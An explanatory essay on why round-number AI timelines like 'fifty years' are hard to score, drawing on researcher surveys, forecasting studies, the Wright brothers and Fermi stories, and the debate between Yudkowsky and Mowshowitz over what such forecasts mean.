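# Gut-feeling AI timelines such as "it will take 50 years", and how they have turned out

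## What is a gut-feeling timeline, and how can it be scored?

Since the 1950s people have been predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence, and many of them have given a round number of years and no reasons. Suppose a reporter asks a computer scientist when machines will be as intelligent as people, and the scientist says, "Oh, fifty years." This answer leaves out most of what a listener would need in order to check it or use it. The scientist hasn't defined the event, so nobody can tell which machine would count. The scientist also hasn't given probabilities for different dates, so fifty years could be a best guess, the date by which AI is nearly certain, or a polite way of saying it won't happen during the scientist's career. And because the scientist gave no reasons, a listener who later learns something new about computers can't work out how much to change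 the number.

A timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a given level, either as one date or as probabilities spread over many dates. A gut-feeling timeline is one given without a stated model, trend or list of steps from which the prediction follows. The person giving it may still have good evidence that they haven't stated. An explicit model consists of written assumptions and a calculation that produces a date, so other people can check the inputs and change them.

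A timeline's length doesn't determine whether it is a gut feeling. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its history with the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected machines to reach a 30% pass rate by 2000 on what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His prediction at least named a test. In 2020, the typical forecast for human-level AI on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, was about 2070, also fifty years away, but the site had specified what would count as human-level AI. By early 2026, that forecast had moved to about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

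### The terms

The waiting time is the number of years between making a prediction and the date predicted. The median date is the date by which a forecaster, or a group taken together, gives the event a 50% chance of happening. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that someone who gives a 50% date should expect to be too early about as often as too late.

Finding a group's median date takes some arithmetic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. For each milestone, half of them named the years by which they gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached; the other half gave their probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which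 the average crossed 50%. For machines that outdo people at every task, that year was 2047. The same curve crossed 10% in 2027, which the single figure "twenty-four years" would leave out.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ enough to change the date of its arrival. Sarma and colleagues list eight. One, from the charter of the AI company OpenAI, covers most economically valuable work. Another scores a system against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 57%. A third, "transformative AI", requires AI to cause a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

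Surveys of researchers more often use HLMI, high-level machine intelligence. The surveys by Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Sarma and colleagues print a different definition, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires only that a machine can do most human professions as well as a typical human. A machine could meet this second standard years before the first.

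It also matters whether the date refers to the first machine in a laboratory, wide use, or visible effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues remark that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) shows why calibration is hard to judge when a forecast gives a date with no probability attached. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Spreading probabilities over possible AGI dates supplies the missing confidence levels, but AGI will arrive at most once, and one event can't establish a frequency to compare them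 with.

### Six ways to arrive at a date

Armstrong and Sotala sorted published predictions about AI by the method behind them and ended up with six.

- A causal model starts from facts about a situation and works out what follows, as a physicist does with momentum and energy. Change the facts and the result changes.
- A non-causal model extends a trend without any account of what drives it. Their example is Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.
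- The outside view puts the case in a group of similar ones and expects it to go the same way: AI will improve exponentially, say, because so much else in computing has.
- A philosophical argument tries to show that AI is impossible, or that some particular problem stands in its way. It bears more on whether than on when.
- Expert authority asks the listener to trust a date because the speaker knows the field.
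- Non-expert authority asks for the same trust on behalf of a journalist, a chief executive, or a physicist talking outside physics.

Gut-feeling timelines rest on the authority of the person making them, expert or not. Armstrong and Sotala give two examples of predictions based simply on the predictor's feelings, one of them from an unpublished manuscript that Armstrong wrote in 2007.

Two years later, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) kept the list but replaced "authority" with the kinder "judgement". Their reason was that many expert predictions about AI have gaps in their logic, which the expert's judgement often has to bridge. In a field this difficult, judgement built up over years of related work may be the best tool anyone has, and they warn outsiders against rejecting it out of hand. This allowance does not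 extend to non-experts. The 2012 paper proposes testing a non-expert's prediction by asking whether it would sound more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

Gut feelings and models are harder to separate than the list suggests. A common argument is that AI will arrive when computers perform as many operations per second as a brain. Anyone can check the calculation, but it gives a date for AI only if computing power is the one thing missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often didn't justify that assumption. Without that justification, the date depends on a hunch even though it looks like the output of a model.

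### Why a score is hard to give

Most predicted dates for AGI have not yet passed, and until AGI arrives, a prediction can only be proved wrong by being too early. A prediction of 2080, for example, can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2080 passes. Of the 95 timelines that Armstrong and Sotala examined, 15 had failed by 2012, all by being too early. A reader who looks only at the predictions that can already be scored will conclude that forecasters are too optimistic, even if most of the remaining dates turn out to be far too late.

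Suppose one person answers "fifty years" in 1976, 1996 and 2016, and the event comes in 2030.

| Year of the answer | Predicted date | True waiting time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2026 | 54 years | 4 years too early |
| 1996 | 2046 | 34 years | 16 years too late |
| 2016 | 2066 | 14 years | 36 years too late |

The predicted date moved back twenty years for every twenty that passed (a slide rate of 1), so each answer was less accurate than the one before, even though the person had more information each time. If someone scores the answers at the start of 2027, before AGI has arrived, one predicted date has passed and two are still open, so the only error on record is a prediction that was too early. Three years later, when AGI arrives, the same answers are on average 16 years too late. If AGI came in 2090 instead, all three would be too early, by 64, 44 and 24 years.

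The record is also biased toward early dates by what people choose to publish and what collectors choose to count. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the large surveys, gives the example of a bet over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's work counted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet that one would, as having made a prediction, but not Mitch Kapor, who bet against it. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to write books about it. AI Impacts compared public statements with survey answers, where these biases are weaker, and very roughly estimated that together they shift the median date by less than a decade.

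Vague targets also make forecasts hard to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to mark. Muehlhauser quotes a much vaguer one from 1964, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would qualify, or one that beat people at chess. Graders still have to decide how to treat such cases. In an exercise described by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Muehlhauser's article, eight experts rated 100 technology forecasts on a five-point scale. The middle grade was "Not Yet", for things that might still happen. A forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower, so one that every panellist graded "Not Yet" counted as a miss, even though it might come true the following year.

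A vague forecast of AGI lets the forecaster choose whether it came true. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Someone who said "fifty years" in 1976 can therefore cite Huang and claim to have been exactly right, while a critic can cite the researchers who disagree and call the forecast a failure. The original answer gives no way to decide between them.

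The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said in advance that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Few people who give a number of years set a target this specific. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes an interview in which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson was asked about machines roughly as good as humans and replaced the question with one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. A brief survey would have given him no room to explain that change.

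The person scoring the predictions also has to guess what some of them mean. Armstrong reduced each prediction in the 2012 collection to a single date, using the midpoint when a predictor gave a range. He had to decide case by case whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date, and that choice can change the recorded waiting time from thirty years to fifteen.

### Three substitutes for a final score

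The proper way to measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts would be to run experiments on many of them and wait, which Muehlhauser estimates would take ten years or more per study. The delay also makes it harder for forecasters to improve. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research in which experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but most people who predict AGI never find out. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) makes the same point about forecasters with proven skill on shorter questions, who get few chances to predict, check and improve when each question takes many years to resolve. For now, the evidence on accuracy comes from three partial checks.

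One way to test a gut-feeling timeline before AGI arrives is to check whether it stays consistent across wordings. A group with a settled view should give nearly the same date for two questions that describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about automating every task and others about automating every occupation, and the median dates were 2047 and 2116. If the questions mean the same thing, at least one of those dates is badly wrong, though Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may have understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently. The check can expose unreliable answers, but passing it doesn't show that an answer is good, since someone who says "fifty years" to every question would pass.

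Dated predictions for smaller tasks can be checked much sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the same series, collected answers from 352 researchers and included 32 milestones short of full human ability. By 2023 the list had grown to 39, including folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. These tasks are also defined more precisely than AGI. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, whether or not it chose to. At least for tasks whose predicted dates have passed, we can detect predictions that were too early as well as ones that were too late. But the tasks can't show how long it takes to get from a list of separate abilities to a machine that has all of them.

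The third check uses short-range numerical forecasts, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by the end of next year. These have a number, a deadline and usually an undisputed answer, and some can be shown to be too low before the deadline. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* covers a survey that asked for end-of-2025 scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median forecast had already been passed by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%. Yet *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded a looser collection of public statements about that year, found that most had expected too much of AI. It warned that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Whether a collection's forecasts turn out too high or too low therefore depends partly on whose forecasts it includes.

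Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to dates decades away. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster may be well calibrated on next year's test scores and poorly calibrated on AGI. The best-known evidence that some people forecast unusually well comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, but most of its questions looked only one to six months ahead.

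## Did the builders of the first aircraft and reactor expect a long wait?

People who argue about long AI timelines often cite two stories about older inventions, whose dates are known. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, but he produced one in 1942. The Wright story is fairly well supported. The Fermi story is probably true too, but Fermi gave a probability without a date, so it is weaker evidence about timelines than its popularity suggests.

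### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The Wright brothers arrived on the North Carolina coast in July 1901 with a bigger glider than anyone had tried to fly before. It produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when Wilbur twisted the wings to turn, it sometimes swung the other way. They still broke the distance record for gliding, with a longest flight of 389 feet according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had come to watch, assured them that nobody had done better. But when Wilbur weighed the time and money they had spent against how much work remained, he considered the season a failure, and they went home in August doubting that they would continue.

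There are three versions of what Wilbur Wright predicted on leaving. The famous one is his own. Accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France at a banquet in Paris on 5 November 1908, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and added that he had avoided predictions ever since. The wording appears in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, an online collection that names the speech but cites no printed text of it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, confirms the banquet and the medal but doesn't record the speech.

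The second version also comes from Wilbur. In a written account that Mississippi State University quotes without a date, he recalled predicting that people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered a much stronger prediction, that nobody would fly for a thousand years. An essay by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both predictions, while the National Park Service's *Road to First Flight* gives only the thousand-year one.

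Wilbur's two versions roughly agree. Fifty years from 1901 was 1951, when he would have been 84 and Orville 80, so both versions meant roughly that neither brother would live to see powered flight. The "thousand years" sounds like exasperation, or a story exaggerated in retelling. Wilbur may also have rounded his original number to fifty, since he was joking at his own expense to people who had just given him a medal. Still, he twice described his 1901 prediction as a wait of several decades, and the actual wait was two years and four months. On 17 December 1903 Orville flew 120 feet in twelve seconds, and by noon Wilbur had stayed up for almost a minute.

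Wilbur's mistaken prediction rested mainly on a problem that the brothers largely explained within four months. In August 1901 they knew only that their wings, designed from published figures for air pressure, didn't produce the lift those figures implied. They couldn't tell how long the problem would take to fix. Chanute then invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers in Chicago, and preparing the speech made him go back over the results. Between October and December the brothers tested some 200 miniature wings in a homemade wind tunnel. They traced much of the missing lift to a pressure coefficient that engineers had used for over a century. The accepted value was 0.0054, and the brothers' data put it near 0.0033.

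Wilbur couldn't have known on the beach that success was two years away, because not knowing how to make a wing lift properly would have felt much the same if it had been fifty. The date also depended partly on what he did next. Chanute urged the brothers to go on because he thought nobody else would come as close for a long time. If they had stopped because of Wilbur's prediction, the first flight would have come later and the prediction would have been less wrong.

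### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's patent

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power by transforming atoms was expecting "the merest moonshine", as *Nature* summarised it that week. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he confined the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, though people often quote it as a declaration that atomic energy was impossible. Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and I. I. Rabi shared Rutherford's opinion.

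With that restriction, Rutherford was right, because in 1933 nobody knew of a reaction that would work. A 1939 biography quotes a bolder statement of his, that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. This was proved wrong in the 1950s, when the first nuclear power stations began to supply electricity. Neither statement gives a number of years, so "moonshine" is a poor example of a long timeline. It better illustrates how people drop a restriction when they repeat a remark.

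Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, transcribed from tapes he made around 1960, Szilard (1968) recalled brooding on it as he walked through the city. As he crossed Southampton Row, he realised that some element might release two neutrons, the uncharged particles in a nucleus, each time it absorbed one. Each of those could split another atom, and a large enough lump of the element would keep the reaction going.

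Szilard had the principle of the chain reaction but spent the next five years failing to find an element that would sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong published figure for the mass of helium. In March 1934 he began filing patents on the chain reaction, and one application mentioned uranium, which would eventually work, as an example of an unstable element. The sensible next step was to test all 92 elements. He asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for the tests, but Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money.

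By the end of 1938 Szilard had ruled out indium, his latest candidate, and given up. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping one of the patents secret, and asked it to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Sixteen days later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard heard the news from a colleague in Princeton, realized at once that the fragments should emit neutrons, and on 26 January sent a telegram cancelling his request.

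That letter is better evidence than the moonshine remark because it is dated and doesn't rely on anyone's memory decades later. Its writer had also believed in the chain reaction for longer than anyone, yet he gave up on it about two weeks before the discovery that made it possible appeared in print.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The story about Fermi also comes from Szilard's tapes. In late January 1939 Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that physicists should keep quiet about neutrons from uranium, in case German scientists used the idea. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, and Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well, 10 per cent," Fermi said. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if they might die of it.

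Szilard told this story about twenty-one years later, several years after Fermi's death, to illustrate a disagreement in which Szilard had turned out to be right. He may have made the wording more striking over time. Even if the quote is exact, it contains no timeline, because Fermi was estimating the chance that a chain reaction was possible at all. His later success doesn't prove that 10% was too low.

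Fermi is also said to have remarked, in about 1940, that fission might yield useful power but that this was fifty years off. That would make him a closer match for Wilbur Wright. The remark circulates in arguments about AI, but its only basis is the memory of one writer, who admitted to having no citation. It shouldn't count as evidence until someone finds a source.

Fermi didn't behave like someone who expected a long wait. By the time Szilard reached him, he had independently thought of the chain reaction, discussed it at a private meeting in Washington, and begun setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons it would need. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and the physicist Walter Zinn found the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi then detected them in his own experiment. That month, Fermi told US Navy officials that uranium might produce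 either a controlled reaction or an explosion, but warned that the data might be too thin for accurate predictions.

Fermi's doubts were reasonable because, as he later recalled, a slightly larger or smaller number of neutrons could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. He and Szilard were also too hopeful at one point in 1939, when their measurements inclined them to believe that uranium and water would sustain a reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them why they were wrong. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter from the US government's 1945 report on the bomb project, physicists in the summer of 1940 still could not decide whether a chain reaction could ever be obtained. Fermi produced one in Chicago two years later. Most other people had little chance to follow this progress because, as Fermi recounts in *Fermi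 on Chicago Pile-1*, the physicists had started to keep their results to themselves.

Wilbur Wright expected a wait of decades and was wrong by nearly fifty years, whereas Fermi was openly unsure, kept measuring, and changed his mind within weeks.

### The predictions that nobody quotes

All of these stories have a selection problem. People remember Wilbur's prediction of fifty years because he flew in 1903. If he had never flown, nobody would have asked him to make a speech in Paris. Suppose a hundred inventors, each working on a different machine, had said "fifty years" in 1901, and two had succeeded by 1904. Later writers would quote those two, and a reader might conclude that "fifty years" usually means "soon", although only 2% of the inventors who said it had succeeded that quickly.

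Many predictions about flight were too optimistic. Great Aviation Quotes also includes the balloonist John Wise, who in 1850 expected the next generation to travel by balloon to any part of the globe at a hundred miles an hour. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent more than $50,000 of government money on a flying machine that failed in October 1903. Two days later, the *New York Times* predicted that a working flying machine would take one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew sixty-nine days after that. The newspaper's mistake is now famous, but far fewer people have heard that Langley, a builder with much more money than the Wrights, thought his machine was ready to fly.

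One guess about nuclear energy was also lucky. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913 and later read by Szilard, put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, almost exactly when it happened, and a war fought with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima. Comparing only Wells with Rutherford could suggest that novelists forecast better than physicists, but two hand-picked forecasters are too few to show that.

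Fusion power, which would come from joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, is the best-known technology that remained far off. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years, so twenty years may have seemed a cautious estimate. Seventy years after his prediction, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. By a generous standard, the prediction might count as fulfilled in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. That was 47 years after Bhabha's deadline, an error about as large as Wilbur's but in the opposite direction.

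Funding complicates the fusion record, as Chanute's encouragement complicates the Wrights'. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration planned for a demonstration plant around 1990 if it got the most money, but with the least money the plant might never be built. Fusion didn't get the larger budgets, and its supporters have blamed the delay on that ever since. They may be partly right, but forecasters who didn't account for funding still got the date wrong.

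One good case is enough to prove that builders can misjudge the time remaining by decades shortly before they succeed. Measuring how often this happens requires a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known.

### Grading a whole list

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts grade all of them for a paper published in 2002, with "Not Yet" as one of the grades. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher figure to long, steady trends in those fields toward lower costs and greater capability.

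If "very likely" means at least 80%, then Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and badly overconfident about most other things. In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found a similar split. Overall accuracy was high, and it was better for technologies that handle information than for those that act on the physical world. This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI from trends in computing, but it doesn't support a guess of "fifty years" made without looking at a trend.

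Muehlhauser reviewed Albright's study and similar ones, including Carie Mullins's 2018 review of long-range forecasts, and concluded that they reveal little about how well people can forecast decades ahead. The old forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities. They also varied in difficulty, and nobody had measured by how much. A list of forecasts can score well by including events that were almost certain to happen.

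These studies also can't measure how often people predict too long a wait, and that limitation matters more here. Kahn and Wiener listed things they expected to happen by 2000, so an entry could be wrong only by predicting something too early. Wilbur Wright made the opposite mistake. To measure how common that is, someone would have to collect predictions that a thing would not happen before a certain date, including all the unremarkable ones that came true.

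## Why does the same number of years keep being given?

Someone who says that a machine is fifty years away may only mean that they can't see how to build it. The best-known case for this reading is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be disastrous, was answering people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until there was a clear sign that AGI was near. He argued that no such sign would come and that most experts would keep saying "decades" until very late. Two other common explanations are that people choose the number for how it sounds and that they never find out it is wrong.

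### Not seeing how to do it

Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do a thing feels much the same fifty years before success as two years before, so people give the same answer at both times. He starts from Wilbur Wright and Fermi, who each doubted something that they achieved two or three years later. He doesn't conclude that a forecast of fifty years really means two, because people also called powered flight decades away when it was.

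If he is right, a listener learns almost nothing about the date from the answer. Suppose experts say "decades" 95% of the time when an invention is fifty years off, and 90% of the time when it is two years off. A listener who thought those two dates equally likely should, after hearing "decades", raise the chance of the later date from 50% to 51%. The argument doesn't support short timelines either, since an expert's confidence that AGI is distant is no evidence that it is close.

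There is little historical evidence for this claim. Wilbur Wright is one good case, but Fermi never gave a reliable date. *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how much such stories can show. Samuel Langley made the opposite mistake because he believed he could see how to build a flying machine, and Homi Bhabha did the same with a fusion reactor. Yudkowsky's account fits people who know they lack a method, but not people who wrongly think they have one.

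He then argues that the date depends on the first group to succeed, which will be working with the best ideas and information available. Most people who give timelines know about as much as the average person in their field, so their failure to see a route is weak evidence about whether the leading group can see one. Fermi knew how to build his reactor three months before it ran, while a physicist outside the project could still have thought that nuclear power was fifty years off. AI companies now have stronger models than the ones they have released, which puts outsiders at a similar disadvantage.

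A reader named Sarah, who worked on applications of AI and expected a longer wait than Yudkowsky did, commented on his essay that hidden progress is always possible but that she saw little sign of it. New research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she doubted this would happen if secret work were far ahead of published work. Her experience was reasonable evidence about 2017, but it wouldn't help someone judge a later year.

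People also judge the remaining work by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back you would have to go for a single graduate student today to be able to do, in a week, anything the whole research community could do with neural networks then. The most common answer was five years. He didn't know how qualified the respondents were, but the figure matched his own impression. But companies pay their best engineers to do things that are barely possible with current tools, so the work feels hard every year, however fast the field is moving. An engineer who estimates the time to AGI from that feeling is estimating how long it would take with this year's tools.

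*Technology Forecasting* describes a related mistake: pessimists often imagine one route to a technology, find a step that looks unlikely to work, and conclude that the technology won't arrive, even though another route could succeed. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working within some period, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Real routes tend to share obstacles, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still higher than the chance for the pessimist's single route.

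### The panel that fell silent

Yudkowsky suspected that most confident talk about distant AGI wasn't based on any model, citing an exchange at a conference as evidence. A panel of famous AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, except for two who kept quiet. During questions, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years.

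Nobody spoke at first. Eventually two panellists answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about the coming decades. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, a program has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, hardly better than guessing, and this panellist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80 or 90% within two years.

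Both answers held up for the two years, which ended around the start of 2019. A few months after the panel, a surprising advance took programs to about 70% on Winograd schemas, and by the end of 2019, less than a year after the deadline, language models were scoring about 90%. At the start of 2019 no robot could be trusted with the dishes in an ordinary home. It took until January 2026 for a robot maker, Figure, to show a humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher on its own. A strict judge might still not count that, because a company's demonstration doesn't establish how often the robot breaks a plate.

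The only account of the panel is Yudkowsky's, and he was arguing against its members. He took the silence to mean that they hadn't thought about future progress until he asked. He reasoned that anyone who can say what will be impossible after ten more years of research should find it easy to say what will be impossible after two.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay but thought this unfair. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models*, Mowshowitz (2017) points out that even someone with a complete model of AI progress wouldn't have that answer ready. They would have to decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%, and whether "impressive" meant hard for researchers or striking to the public. Then they would have to search through many feats for the least impressive one that was still safe to name. The people asked also had a reason to keep quiet, because Demis Hassabis,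 the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his staff to work on whatever they named. He thought a pause followed by two hesitant answers was what an audience should hope for from people who were thinking.

Mowshowitz also denied that long-range forecasts must depend on short-range ones. Someone might believe that each advance in AI will be much harder than the last, or that the kinds of AI that make money will never lead to AGI. Either belief implies that AGI is far away, but not much about the next two years. A reader who agreed with him compared the problem to climate, which scientists can predict decades ahead even though they can't predict the weather.

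The comparison works if AGI requires a long series of separate advances. If it requires forty, one after another, and the wait for each averages a year but is as unpredictable as the decay of a radioactive atom, the next could take a month or three years. The total would average forty years with a standard deviation of only about six, because slow steps and fast ones partly cancel out. If AGI instead requires a single insight, with the same kind of random wait but an average of forty years, the standard deviation is also forty years, and the insight has a 22% chance of coming within ten.

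Armstrong and Sotala make much the same distinction between "grind", which takes labour and money, and "insight", which takes a new idea. People predict fairly well how long grind will take. Video game release dates, for instance, are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. The timing of insight is much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem of that kind.

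So the panellists could reasonably have said "decades" without knowing what the next two years would bring, but only if they believed in something like the forty steps. In that example, researchers have less than a 2% chance of completing six steps in two years, so the best answer to Yudkowsky's question would be the sixth step, though a panellist might well hesitate between the sixth and the fourth. A late step, such as the thirtieth, would be easy to name and quite safe, but not very interesting. Mowshowitz's reply therefore shows that the panellists' silence didn't prove ignorance, but not that any of them had a list of steps, and nothing in Yudkowsky's account suggests that they did.

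Another reader challenged Mowshowitz, arguing that a forecast is close to untestable if no success in AI, however impressive, would make the forecaster expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who would push the date back when AI disappoints must also be willing to bring it forward when AI does better than expected. Otherwise the date can only move later.

A person can also have reasons to expect a long wait without having a date in mind. Sarah, the commenter who doubted that secret research was far ahead, gave several reasons, including that AI systems were poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another and that human-like intelligence would need new theory. But she admitted that when people had pressed her for numbers, her answers had contradicted each other. She had thought about what AI lacked, but she still didn't know how many years it would take to develop. Some of the panellists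 may have been in the same position.

### Choosing a number for how it sounds

Mowshowitz suspected that incentives explained most of what Yudkowsky had seen. A researcher who says AGI is near looks foolish if it doesn't come, and gets little credit if it does, because by then everyone will have more urgent things to think about. Saying "decades" carries no such risk. Some panelists may have a model of AI progress and still give the safer answer.

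The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to a similar pressure. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hide their worry while checking whether anyone else is worried, so they all look calm. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected AI researchers to behave like the students, each reluctant to be the first to sound worried. But the experiment measured reactions to visible smoke, and a researcher who gives a date privately has no one else's reaction to copy.

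The rule that AI is always about thirty years away is called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He acknowledged Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Platt's law extends this complaint to everyone's forecasts, where it is only roughly true, since published dates cluster at 15 to 25 years away, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 put machines that could do every task about 45 years away.

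To avoid ambiguity, Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. "Within thirty years" sounds as reasonable in 2026 as it did in 1993, but a forecast that names 2030 becomes less likely to come true with each year that the event fails to happen.

Scott Alexander, an essayist who writes about forecasting, suggests a reason for Platt's law in Asterisk. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research will produce the breakthrough, but close enough that the speaker doesn't seem to be claiming that some obstacle will last forever. Many listeners can expect to be alive by then, which makes the forecast interesting, and the forecaster will probably have retired. Thirty years is therefore a good choice for someone who has no idea but wants to say that AI is difficult and possible. It conveys this in any year, so a person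 can repeat it for decades without noticing that the predicted date keeps moving.

Retirement can't be the whole reason. Armstrong and Sotala found almost the same pattern of predicted waiting times among experts as among journalists, novelists and other outsiders. Novelists have no career in AI research to protect, but they may still want a number that sounds sensible, so the comparison counts more against Alexander's point about careers than against his general idea.

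The incentive also changes with the audience. In 2017 a researcher could seem level-headed by saying AGI was decades away, while the head of an AI company raising money today has reason to say it is close. If people choose timelines partly for how they sound, short timelines deserve as much suspicion as long ones.

### Never finding out

Perhaps people repeat the number because nothing corrects them. Psychologists have studied which kinds of task let experts develop good judgement. Armstrong and Sotala combined two reviews, by James Shanteau (1992) and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), into a list of ten conditions. They thought that AI timelines clearly met only one, which is that people expect some errors. Applying the list to AGI gives a similar result.

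| Experts tend to judge well when | Do AGI timelines meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | No. AI changes between one prediction and the next. |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Unclear. AGI would be a machine, but people define it by what it does. |
| they agree about what they are judging | No. Definitions of AGI differ. |
| the problem is fairly predictable | Only if AGI needs no new insight. |
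| people expect some errors | Yes. |
| the task repeats | No. AGI will arrive at most once. |
| they get feedback | Almost none until AGI arrives. |
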